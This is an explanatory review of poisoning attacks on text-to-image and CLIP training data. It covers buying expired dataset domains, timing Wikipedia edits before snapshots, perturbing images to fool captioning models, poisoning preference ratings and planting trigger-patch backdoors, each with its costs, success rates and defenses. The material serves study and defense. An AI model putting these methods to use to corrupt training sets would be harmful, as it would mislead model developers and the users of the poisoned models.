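# Data poisoning of text-to-image training sets, and the detection of poisoned or copyrighted images

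## What is data poisoning, and how does a text-to-image model learn from image-text pairs?

Data poisoning means changing some of the data a machine-learning model learns from so that the trained model behaves as the poisoner wants. Text-to-image models, which make pictures from written descriptions, are an obvious target because their training data comes mostly from the open web and almost nobody checks it first. Poisoning would affect many people, since OpenAI says users create 4 billion images a week with its generator alone, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Not all poisoning is malicious. Some artists use Nightshade, a tool that alters their pictures so that they poison models trained on them without permission. Some owners add a dataset watermark, a hidden mark that should leave a detectable trace in any model trained on the images.

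Data poisoning is easy to confuse with a better-known attack, the adversarial example, in which someone alters an image to fool a classifier that has already been trained. The attacker computes a perturbation, a small change to the image's pixels that people hardly notice but models react to, so that the classifier labels a photo of a dog "cat". The model itself doesn't change, and it still labels the next dog photo "dog" unless someone alters that one too. A poisoner instead tampers with the training data, which puts the fault in the model's weights and passes it on to everyone who later uses the model. Many poisoners also compute perturbations for the images they plant.

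### From web pages to training pairs

A text-to-image model trains on image-text pairs, each consisting of an image and its caption. For web-scale datasets, collectors use each image's alt-text as the caption rather than having captions written for training. Alt-text is text in a web page's HTML that describes an image for screen readers, search engines and browsers that fail to load it.

LAION-5B, the largest public collection of image-text pairs when it came out in 2022, is an example of how such datasets are built. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, selected the images that had alt-text, guessed the language of each text and downloaded the pictures. They dropped pairs with fewer than 5 characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. Then they used CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into one space,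 to score how well each caption matched its image, and discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This last step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates, leaving 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

The captions that remain can still be odd. One photo of Tokyo, for example, is captioned "pink, japan, aesthetic image". LAION-5B contains web addresses and captions but no image files, so each developer has to download the images again. Stable Diffusion, the open image generator used in much of the poisoning research, was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, although Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only.

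Conceptual Captions, or CC3M, is nearly two thousand times smaller, with about 3 million pairs. It also consists of web images and alt-text, but these were cleaned more thoroughly. It is small enough for researchers to train dozens of models on it, each with a different amount of poisoned data.

### CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of matching images and texts close together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs from the internet. Training goes batch by batch. In a batch of *N* pairs, the program compares every image with every caption, which gives *N*² combinations, of which *N* are real pairs. It then adjusts both encoders so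 that the similarity of the real pairs rises and that of all other combinations falls. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, write out the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{jj}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{jk}/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{kk}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{jk}/\tau)}$$

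where $s_{jk}$ is the similarity between image *j* and caption *k* (the cosine of the angle between their embeddings) and τ is a learned number, the temperature, that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches. The first sum grades the choice of a caption for each image, the second the choice of an image for each caption. Take a batch of two pairs, a dog photo captioned "a dog in the snow" and a cat photo captioned "a cat on a sofa". The loss falls when the dog photo moves towards the dog caption and away from the cat caption. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each real match competes with tens of thousands of wrong ones.

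This formula has no term for what the picture actually shows, so if someone swaps the two captions before training, the model learns to associate the dog photo with "cat".

CLIP matters for poisoning partly because developers use it to classify images and filter training data. In zero-shot classification, CLIP classifies images without a labelled training set. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP assigns the image to the sentence with the most similar embedding. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, matching an older network trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million labelled images. CLIP is also the usual tool for filtering out image-text pairs whose captions don't match their images, as in LAION-5B. This filter checks only how well the image and caption match, so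 a pair that scores well gets through regardless of who made it.

Image generators use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) lists the text encoders used in the Stable Diffusion family. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 use OpenAI's CLIP, versions 2.0 and 2.1 use an open reproduction called OpenCLIP, and SDXL, their larger successor, uses one of each.

### Latent diffusion

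A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise from images step by step, guided by text. Stable Diffusion does this on compressed images. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design to save computing power. An encoder shrinks the image to a smaller grid of numbers, the latent *z*, and a decoder can turn a latent back into an image. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 × 512 pixel image becomes a 64 × 64 grid.

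During training the program picks a random step *t* and mixes random noise ε into the latent, giving $z_t = a_t z + b_t \varepsilon$. The later the step, the less picture and the more noise. The network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the encoded caption $c(y)$, and has to estimate the noise. Its loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

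To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise, removes a little of it at each step, guided by the user's prompt, and decodes the result.

The caption influences the model's estimate most when the latent is very noisy, because hardly any shape remains and the caption is the best available clue to what the image shows. As long as images captioned "dog" show dogs, the model has a lower error when it assumes a dog. If enough of them show cats, it does better by assuming a cat. The clean pairs continue to teach the model that "dog" means a dog, so the outcome depends on the balance between clean and poisoned pairs.

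Text enters the network through cross-attention. For each location in the latent the network computes a query *Q*, and for each word of the caption a key *K* and a value *V* (strictly for each token, a word or piece of a word). It then combines them as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax part is a table of weights, with one entry for the influence of each word on each location. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, plotted these weights for Google's generator Imagen and found that the pixels of a bear attach to the word "bear". When they changed one word of a prompt and kept the old weights, the composition stayed and the object changed. Stable Diffusion has such a map for every word too, and *Towards Understanding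 Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (2024) adds that a simple classifier can tell the colour or the animal from the map alone. A single word thus has its own route into the picture, which makes it plausible that an attacker can corrupt one word and leave most others working.

### Newer generators

The generators of 2025 and 2026 differ from Stable Diffusion 2 (2022) and SDXL (2023) in ways that matter for poisoning. The network is now usually a transformer in which text and image influence each other. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that older designs feed in a fixed encoding of the text, whereas newer ones update text and image together at every layer. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design and combined it with a different path from picture to noise.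 The path is a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)z + t\varepsilon$, and the network learns the direction of travel along it. *Pareto-Enhanced Portrait Generation* (2026) treats this kind of network and flow training as the basis of modern text-to-image models, and cites FLUX, from Black Forest Labs, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image.

Esser and colleagues show that the objective for the new path equals the old noise-estimation loss with different weights on the steps, so the model still learns from a caption by using it to reduce its error.

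Changes in data handling probably matter more to a poisoner. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a generator that processes prompts with a full vision-language model instead of CLIP's text encoder. Its developers built a captioning system that writes detailed descriptions, with separate schemes for ordinary photos, text-heavy images and diagrams. They still remove badly matched pairs with a CLIP filter, and after the main training they add a round on selected high-quality data and another that optimises for human preferences. If a developer's own software writes the caption, an attacker's false alt-text may never reach the model, while altered pixels still do. This is an inference from how such a pipeline works, and confirming it would take an experiment. Results on SDXL are good evidence of how poisoning works but weaker evidence about any particular 2026 system.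 Closed commercial generators are even harder to judge because outsiders cannot inspect their design, as Podell and colleagues complained in 2023.

### Kinds of poisoning

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) describes the general case of data poisoning, in which an attacker adds a set of poisoned examples *P* to a clean training set *X*, and the victim trains a model on $X' = X \cup P$. The model works well in most situations but misbehaves in the ones the attacker chose.

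In targeted poisoning, an attacker tries to make a classifier mislabel one particular image. For example, the attacker adds copies of one dog photo to the training set, with various captions about cats. The trained model then labels that photo "cat" but still labels photos of other dogs correctly.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, an attacker puts a small checkerboard patch on many different photos and captions them all as cats. The trained model then labels any picture with the patch as a cat, even a dog photo that wasn't in the training data, but still labels pictures without the patch correctly. In an image generator, the trigger can be a word in the prompt that makes the model produce the attacker's picture. Users who don't type that word notice nothing unusual. Like an adversarial example, a backdoor attack needs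 an altered input, but the alteration works only because the model learned to respond to it during training.

Concept poisoning makes a generator draw the wrong thing for an ordinary word, without needing a trigger. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) uses as its main example an attacker who adds pictures of cats with captions about dogs to the training data. The trained model then generates a cat for the prompt "a dog running in snow", and this affects every user who asks for a dog. Because a generator takes in words and returns images, the attacker pairs the word "dog" with the wrong picture, whereas someone poisoning a classifier, which takes in an image and returns a word, would pair a dog photo with the wrong word.

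In all three attacks, the poison can be easier or harder to spot. A cat picture captioned "dog" is dirty-label poison, because the caption visibly does not match the image. Clean-label poison has captions that fit the images. The attacker may take a real photo of a dog with an accurate caption and add a perturbation that makes the photo resemble a cat to the model, which is roughly what the finished Nightshade tool does. To plant a backdoor, the attacker may instead put the trigger patch on photos whose captions already mention cats, a variant that Huang and colleagues describe. The patch can be in plain view, because "clean" refers only to the match between caption and image.

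The attacker's access matters as much as her aim. Huang and colleagues separate data poisoning, where the attacker only adds samples to someone else's training set, from training manipulation, where she also controls the training objective and then releases the finished model for others to download. Shan and colleagues point out that earlier backdoor attacks on diffusion models needed the second kind of access, since they changed the denoising steps or the loss. Such attacks are a reason to be careful with downloaded models, but they are little help in judging the risk that strangers' uploads pose to a developer who trains on scraped images.

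Poisoned images can also enter at different stages of training. Training the first Stable Diffusion from scratch cost about $600,000, according to a figure cited by Shan and colleagues, so developers often prefer continued training, which updates a trained base model on newly collected data. Stable Diffusion versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 were all made this way. Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a small dataset, often just 10 to 20 pictures by one artist. A handful of poisoned images is a large share of such a dataset, though it would be a tiny fraction of LAION-5B.

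### How researchers measure attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted how many gave the chosen image the chosen label. Measuring success for an image generator requires judging what the generated image shows, such as whether it contains a cat. Shan and colleagues used both a CLIP-based classifier and human judges for this. Two success rates may therefore use different definitions of success.

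The poisoning rate is the fraction of training pairs that are poisoned, or *M*/(*M* + *N*) for *M* poisoned and *N* clean pairs. The rate means little without the number of poisoned pairs. A rate of 0.01% is 300 pairs in CC3M, which one person can produce in an afternoon, but 585,000 in LAION-5B.

A detector usually gives each pair a score and flags those beyond some threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of poisoned pairs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean pairs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are poisoned. When poison is rare, precision can be very low even if the other two rates are good. Suppose CC3M contains 300 poisoned pairs and a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 297 of the poisoned pairs but also about 30,000 clean ones, so its precision is about 1%. Precision would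 reach about 50% only if the false positive rate fell to 0.01%.

How much this matters depends on what happens to the flagged images. A developer can discard 30,000 good pairs out of 3 million with little loss. The same two rates apply to tests of whether a model was trained on a given image, with used and unused images in place of poisoned and clean ones. In those tests, a false positive can mean accusing a company of copying a work it never used.

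## How can poisoned pairs get into a training set?

Most research on data poisoning assumes an attacker who can already change the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how she could get her data into the training set. If she uploads a manipulated picture somewhere, she has to hope that the next dataset covers that part of the web. They showed that she can often avoid this uncertainty by taking over web addresses that a published dataset already lists, or by editing a website just before a scheduled copy is made.

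### Buying expired domains

Many web-scale image datasets, like LAION-5B, contain web addresses and captions instead of pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. The list stays the same after publication, but the pictures at those addresses can change. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this "split-view poisoning", because the curator who made the list and the developer who later downloads from it see different pictures.

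Suppose a shop's website shows a photo with the alt-text "a red apple", and a curator adds the photo's address and caption to a dataset. Two years later the shop closes and stops paying for its domain name, so anyone can register it. The attacker buys the domain and puts a picture of her choice at the old address. As long as she keeps paying for the domain, every developer who downloads the dataset gets her picture with the caption "a red apple", so she doesn't need to know when they will download it. She can't change the caption, but the dataset is public, so she can search it for domains whose captions contain the word she wants.

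To measure how much of each dataset an attacker could buy control of, the team used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. Older datasets had more expired domains, but new ones had some too. COYO-700M, a set of 747 million pairs, came out during the study, and on its release day an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Collecting the pairs had taken nearly a year, long enough for some domains to expire.

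At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, a 2021 predecessor of LAION-5B, that is about 40,000 images. In most attempts, only 1,000 images per target were needed to mislead a CLIP model trained on a poisoned copy of the same dataset. Carlini and colleagues write that an attacker could control 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets for $1,000. Their dataset-by-dataset figures are somewhat lower, from at least 0.01% to at least 0.61%. Some of these figures are below, with image counts calculated from the size of each dataset.

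| Dataset | Pairs or images | On expired domains | For sale for $1,000 | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| CC3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 600 |

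The attack only harms people who download a dataset after the attacker has bought the domains. To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests. They received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary web crawlers. They therefore counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on their domains, and if those addresses made up at least half of its requests to the domains. For CC3M, only 64 of 2,401 monthly visitors met both conditions. Even with these conditions, the team counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. Their servers answered every image request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned none of them.

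### Editing just before a snapshot

Some websites let anyone edit their content and rely on moderators to undo malicious edits soon afterward. Wikipedia is the main example. It forbids crawling of the live site and instead publishes complete copies, called snapshots, which developers use for training. If a malicious edit is online when the snapshot program reaches the article, it stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

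The attacker needs to know when the program will copy a given article. The English Wikipedia starts its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the program goes through the articles in a fixed order at a nearly constant speed. So the time for article *i* is approximately

$$t_i \approx t_0 + \left(t_i^{\text{prev}} - t_0^{\text{prev}}\right)$$

where $t_0$ is the start of the new snapshot and the values marked "prev" belong to the last one. If the program copied an article nine hours after the start last time, it will probably do so again. Wikipedia doesn't publish the copying time of each article, but anyone can estimate it by checking which edits made it into the previous snapshot. Most of the team's predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

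An edit doesn't get into the snapshot if it comes after the program has copied the article or if an editor reverts it before the program does so. In 18 months of edit history, about 32% of reverts took longer than an hour. From this and the errors in their predictions, the team estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. The estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Their median was higher than the English figure, at 8.2%, mostly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots.

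The team calculated these figures without making any edits, and they concede that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on a large scale. They also measured edits to articles in general, which matter most for language models. Some image datasets list many pictures from Wikipedia, but nobody has measured how often frontrunning would work for image-text pairs.

### Hashes and delays

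The standard defense against split-view poisoning is to check that each image has not changed since the curator collected it. The curator computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes, and publishes it with the image's address and caption. The download program computes the hash again and discards the image if the two hashes differ. Carlini and colleagues suggested this to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now come with hashes: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

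A hash mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because the hash also changes when a website recompresses a photo, resizes it or uploads a sharper version. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as in 2018. Requiring matching hashes would therefore remove about two thirds of the dataset to prevent an attack that might not happen. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional for this reason. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can create a picture with the same perceptual hash as the original.

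Publishing hashes also doesn't help if download programs don't check them. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the study, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them.

A conference reviewer of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and that three more had come out without hashes after they first published their findings. The reviewer is right that the attack exposes no deep flaw in machine learning, but developers who skip the checks are still vulnerable to it.

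Those three datasets are from 2023, so it's unclear how many of the image datasets released in 2025 and 2026 have hashes and how many developers check them. Companies often don't disclose what they train on. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 image generators released from 2022 to 2024 and found no concrete information about the training data or captions of three, including SDXL and FLUX. Nine of the other ten used images from the internet. A company that crawls the web itself and keeps the files it examined isn't exposed to split-view poisoning, because it never downloads the images a second time.

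Hashes don't protect against images that were already poisoned when the curator found them. If someone posts altered pictures on their own website, the hash only confirms that every developer gets the same altered pictures. Large crawls such as Common Crawl have no earlier, trusted copy to compare with. Carlini and colleagues mention accepting an image-text pair only if it appears on many different websites as a possible defense, but they leave it to future work.

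Two proposed defenses against frontrunning are for Wikipedia to copy its articles in random order, or to hold each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 89.5% of them from a single malicious edit. Holding a snapshot for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Neither defense stops an attacker who picks neglected articles or makes changes that look legitimate. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

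### When a model writes the captions

The attacker in the apple example needs the web caption to survive until training. Often it doesn't, because many developers now run each image through a vision-language model, a language model that can process pictures, and train on the description it writes. OpenAI reported in 2023 that this made DALL-E 3 much better. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, every later generator whose developer documents its training data was made this way, and all of these developers except OpenAI and Google used a captioning model that anyone can download.

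Recaptioning should block poison that relies on false alt-text, though not clean-label poison such as Nightshade's, which Shan and colleagues tested with a captioner. The captioner is also itself a model that perturbations can fool. Wu and colleagues exploit this in what they call adversarial mislabeling. Say the attacker wants a generator to draw statues when users ask for cats. She takes a photo of a statue, $x_r$, and a photo of a cat, $x_t$, and looks for a perturbation δ that solves

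$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\phi(x_r+\delta),\ \phi(x_t)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta|<\epsilon$$

Here φ is the captioner's image encoder, which turns a picture into the numbers its language model uses, and Dist is the distance between two sets of these numbers. The limit ε was 16/255, so no colour value could change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. People still see a statue, but the encoder's output is now close to its output for the cat, so the captioner describes a cat. The developer's own software then creates a dirty-label pair, and the attacker doesn't need to control the caption.

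The team tested LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, three open captioners that developers have used for training data. They counted an attack as successful only if the caption named the cat and not the statue, and matched the cat photo better according to CLIP. The attack worked 71% to 73% of the time on images from LAION-Aesthetics, a subset chosen for visual appeal, and 89% to 93% of the time on a set of more detailed photographs. Asking CogVLM for a caption in five different ways made little difference.

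They then fine-tuned generators on the resulting pairs to corrupt 25 concepts at once, using 125 altered images per concept. To score the attack, they used CLIP to sort the generated pictures into 100 concepts and counted how often a picture did not show what the prompt asked for. The mismatch rate was 95% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% for SDXL and 99% for FLUX, compared with about 9% for a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1. With 25 altered images per concept, the rate for Stable Diffusion 2.1 was still 58%.

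Although 125 images per concept is a small number, across 25 concepts they add up to 3,125 of the 12,500 training pairs, or 25%. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that the team trained from scratch had a lower poisoning rate of 2.5%, or 12,500 of about 500,000 pairs, and it failed 97% of the time. Every altered image in these tests had already fooled the captioner, so a real attacker would have to plant more than 125 images per concept to end up with 125 that fool it.

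The altered images usually worked better as poison than plain statue photos with a false "cat" caption. They made Stable Diffusion 2.1 fail 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the plain photos. Wu and colleagues suggest that the perturbation raises the model's error on the altered images, so training changes the weights more. On FLUX, the plain photos worked just as well.

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker has a copy of the captioner. Without one, the basic attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, because the perturbation fits one encoder too closely. The team therefore optimised the perturbation against eight public CLIP encoders at once. The new images fooled BLIP-3 81% of the time and LLaVA 73%, but CogVLM only 19%, probably because its encoder differs more from those eight. They also fooled a commercial captioner from Microsoft 42% of the time and one from Google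 45%.

The success rate of "over 73%" against these two services in the paper's abstract is for the second stage. Generators trained on images that had already fooled the service failed for 73% (Google) or 82% (Microsoft) of pictures. A 42% success rate is still enough for a patient attacker, because she can send her images to the service and publish only those that work. 1,000 captions cost $0.60 at Microsoft and $1.50 at Google. This doesn't help her against a company whose captioner outsiders can't query, unless her images happen to fool that captioner too.

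### Protecting the captioner

Simple measures stop the basic attack. When Wu and colleagues compressed the images as JPEGs before captioning them, the attack's success rate against CogVLM fell to zero. Blurring cut it to 11% and adding random noise to 26%. Using CLIP to compare each generated caption with its image removed all the poisoned pairs, with a false positive rate of 5%. Filters for ugly images and poor captions caught only 6% and 1% of the poisoned pairs, respectively, because the pictures look fine and the captions are well written.

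An attacker who knows about these measures can plan for them. When the team added simulated JPEG compression to the optimisation, along with a term that rewards a high CLIP score between the altered image and the false caption, the success rate after compression rose to 89% and the CLIP filter caught only 6% of the poisoned images. Real attackers may rarely know a company's exact defences, but the images optimised against eight encoders held up almost as well without being designed to evade these measures. They fooled the captioner 77% of the time after JPEG compression, and the CLIP filter caught 13% of them.

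The remaining defense, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations from pictures. It cut the success rate of the improved attack to 1.7%, but it damaged ordinary pictures so much that more than a quarter of the training set would fall below the usual CLIP threshold. It also took over 26 days to clean 50,000 images on one graphics card. At that speed, cleaning LAION-400M would take a thousand such cards about seven months.

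A developer can also use several captioners, as Nvidia does for its generator SANA. When the developer chose at random among captions from three captioners, the attack mislabelled 38% of images, and the generator still failed for 60% of pictures. When the developer always kept the caption with the highest CLIP score, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, because the attacker had optimised for that score. Choosing at random among varied captioners therefore seems better, though the evidence is a single small experiment.

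Wu and colleagues notified both companies. Microsoft replied that the work had no security impact. The team includes creators of Nightshade and plans to release a similar tool for artists, called Hemlock, so it has an interest in the attack working. It has published the code for its attacks on the three open captioners, so others can check those results.

Another attack on captioners, *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026), uses a single perturbation to make the captioner BLIP write a chosen caption for almost any picture. The perturbation changes 7 of the 577 small squares into which BLIP divides an image, and it worked in 94% to 96% of cases. An attacker could add it to thousands of pictures without computing anything new. However, Parekh needed full access to BLIP, tested on sets of only 50 images and didn't train a generator on the results.

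The captioner may also have been trained on poisoned data. In *Object-oriented backdoor attack against image captioning*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024) slightly changed pixels in the regions of training images that contain objects. The trained captioner described normal images correctly but wrote unrelated sentences for images with the same kind of change. Li, Zhong and colleagues assumed the attacker had access to the whole training set, which is much harder to get than one expired domain.

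### Poisoning human ratings

Besides captioned images, newer generators learn from preference data, which also comes from outside. After the main training, many developers ask people which of two generated pictures they prefer and adjust the model accordingly. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that every surveyed generator with a public technical report since August 2025 used such data.

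In an attack by Duan and colleagues, a contributor submits pairs of pictures for rating. One picture in each pair is attractive and fits the prompt, but has a perturbation that makes it resemble something else to the model that learns from the ratings. The other picture is worse, so raters honestly choose the attractive one, and the model learns to reward the hidden content. The attack succeeded in up to 96.88% of cases, but the researchers assumed, without testing it, that an attacker could join the group of people who supply such data.

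Preference training can also undo earlier poisoning. The researchers poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 during fine-tuning so that it drew Donald Trump when asked for a joker. The effect gradually faded when they then trained the model on clean preferences, using varied prompts about jokers. An attack that works straight after fine-tuning may therefore be weaker in a finished product.

### Has anyone done it outside research?

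There appears to be no documented case of anyone poisoning a web-scale image dataset outside research. Carlini and colleagues knew of none and looked for signs of split-view poisoning in CC3M and LAION-400M by searching for domains that had changed owners and whose images had also changed. In CC3M, they compared current images with the originals on every domain with more than 10 images. One domain met both conditions, but its new owner was a domain speculator who returned an advertisement for every request.

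In LAION-400M, 183 million images had changed by August 2022. The team checked a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious, which shows how common harmless changes are. This is decent evidence that, up to 2022, nobody had attacked these two datasets by buying domains. The check doesn't cover later years, and it can't detect poison that was already online when the curator first collected the image.

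Artists who use Nightshade deliberately post poisoned images on the open web. But the presence of these images online isn't evidence that they have entered a large training set or changed a model trained on it.

The closest real case involves text, not image-text pairs. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) audited Common Crawl, the archive LAION-5B was drawn from, and reported early evidence of state-adjacent propaganda in it. The report concludes that the training data of language models has already been compromised. This supports the view that outsiders with an agenda can get material into the archives developers use.

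## How few poisoned pairs does it take to mislead an image classifier?

An attacker may need to add only a handful of poisoned pairs to a training set to make CLIP mislabel a chosen photo. Three poisoned pairs among 3 million were enough in 40% of attempts. These attacks build on earlier work with supervised classifiers, which learn from images that people have labelled. In that work, the poison usually made up a much larger share of the data.

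### Supervised classifiers

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that a classifier can contain a backdoor without its owner noticing. In their scenario, the owner pays a cloud company to train the network or downloads a trained one, and a malicious trainer adds a trigger to some of the training images and gives them false labels. One of their networks recognised normal American street signs almost as well as a clean network did, but it classified a stop sign with a special sticker as a speed limit sign. The owner would normally miss this, because ordinary test photos don't include the sticker. When Gu and colleagues retrained the network on Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

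This attacker controls the whole training process, so she can poison as many images as she likes. Huang and colleagues put the usual poisoning rate for backdoors in supervised classifiers at 1% to 10%. At that rate, she would poison at least 12,800 of ImageNet's 1.28 million images, and a human checker could see that many of them had the wrong label.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, found a way to do without false labels. Say the attacker wants the classifier to label one particular fish photo, *t*, as a dog. She takes a dog photo, *b*, and computes a poisoned version of it:

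$$p = \arg\min_x \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\lVert x - b\rVert^2$$

Here *f* gives an image's features, the numbers that the network's last layer uses to choose a label. The first term brings the poisoned photo's features close to those of the fish photo, while the second keeps its pixels close to those of the original dog photo. β sets the balance between the two terms. A person would correctly label the result "dog". During training, the network moves the boundary between its two classes so that the poisoned photo falls on the dog side. The fish photo has nearly the same features, so it usually ends up on that side too. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision.

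The experiment retrained only the last layer of an already trained network to tell dogs from fish. In all 1,099 trials, each with a different target photo, one poisoned photo among 1,801 training images was enough to make the network misclassify the target. Accuracy on other photos fell by only 0.2% on average. But the setup made the attack easy because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images. It could therefore fit every image exactly, including the poisoned one.

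The attack was harder when training updated all layers, because the earlier layers learned to distinguish the poisoned image from the target. In this setting, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded at most 60% of the time. Their network started from trained weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) was the first to demonstrate clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch.

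### Changing the label of one photo in CLIP

CLIP has no fixed list of labels for the attacker to falsify. She can only try to move an image's embedding and hope that it ends up closest to the sentence for the wrong class. For this, Carlini and Terzis pair the chosen image $x'$ with many captions about the wrong class:

$$P = \{(x', c) : c \in C\}$$

To make CLIP label a dog photo "basketball", the attacker can build the caption set *C* by searching the training data for captions that contain the word. Some are misleading, such as a caption about a basketball hoop beside a country house, but most describe the game or the ball. She can also use the 80 standard sentences that OpenAI wrote for zero-shot classification, such as "a photo of a basketball", if she expects the model's users to rely on them.

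The captions have to differ because the attack works only if training moves the dog photo's embedding towards the false captions, and training could instead move the captions' embeddings towards the photo. If one caption were repeated many times, training could move just that caption. Moving 20 different captions is a larger change than moving one image, and clean pairs with similar captions pull the text embeddings back towards pictures of basketball. This is Carlini and Terzis's reasoning, not a measured result, but a later experiment with more varied captions, described below, supports it.

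The experiments used CLIP models trained on two sets of captioned photos, CC3M and YFCC. Each attack used a photo and a wrong ImageNet class, both picked at random. With three poisoned pairs among CC3M's 3 million, the model gave the photo the chosen class 40% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a random guess among the 1,000 classes. With 15 poisoned pairs among YFCC's 15 million, the attack worked 20% of the time. The poisoning did not measurably lower the models' accuracy on other images.

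Carlini and Terzis say that filters that remove duplicate images offer little protection, because adding slight noise makes each copy different. But they describe the attack as mainly a future danger, since in 2021 they knew of no security-critical system that relied on such a classifier.

### From one photo to a trigger

To plant a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis replaced the single photo with many different photos that all carry the same patch:

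$$P = \{(x_i \oplus b,\ c) : c \in C\}$$

The symbol ⊕ means pasting the patch *b* onto the photo $x_i$. The photos have little in common except the patch, so the model learns to associate the patch with the captions. The patch was a checkerboard of 16 × 16 pixels on images of 224 × 224, about 0.5% of their area. With 300 poisoned pairs in CC3M, or 0.01% of the dataset, the backdoor succeeded 50% of the time in zero-shot classification.

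Measuring this at three poisoning rates took about 10,000 hours of GPU time. A model can hold many targeted attacks at once but only one backdoor of this kind, so the team needed 32 new models for each rate. For further experiments they used a measure that takes less computation, the backdoor z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the patch raises the average similarity of two random images. In a model trained with 0.01% poisoned data, the patch largely outweighed what the photos showed, raising the similarity from about 0.1 to 0.78, or five standard deviations.

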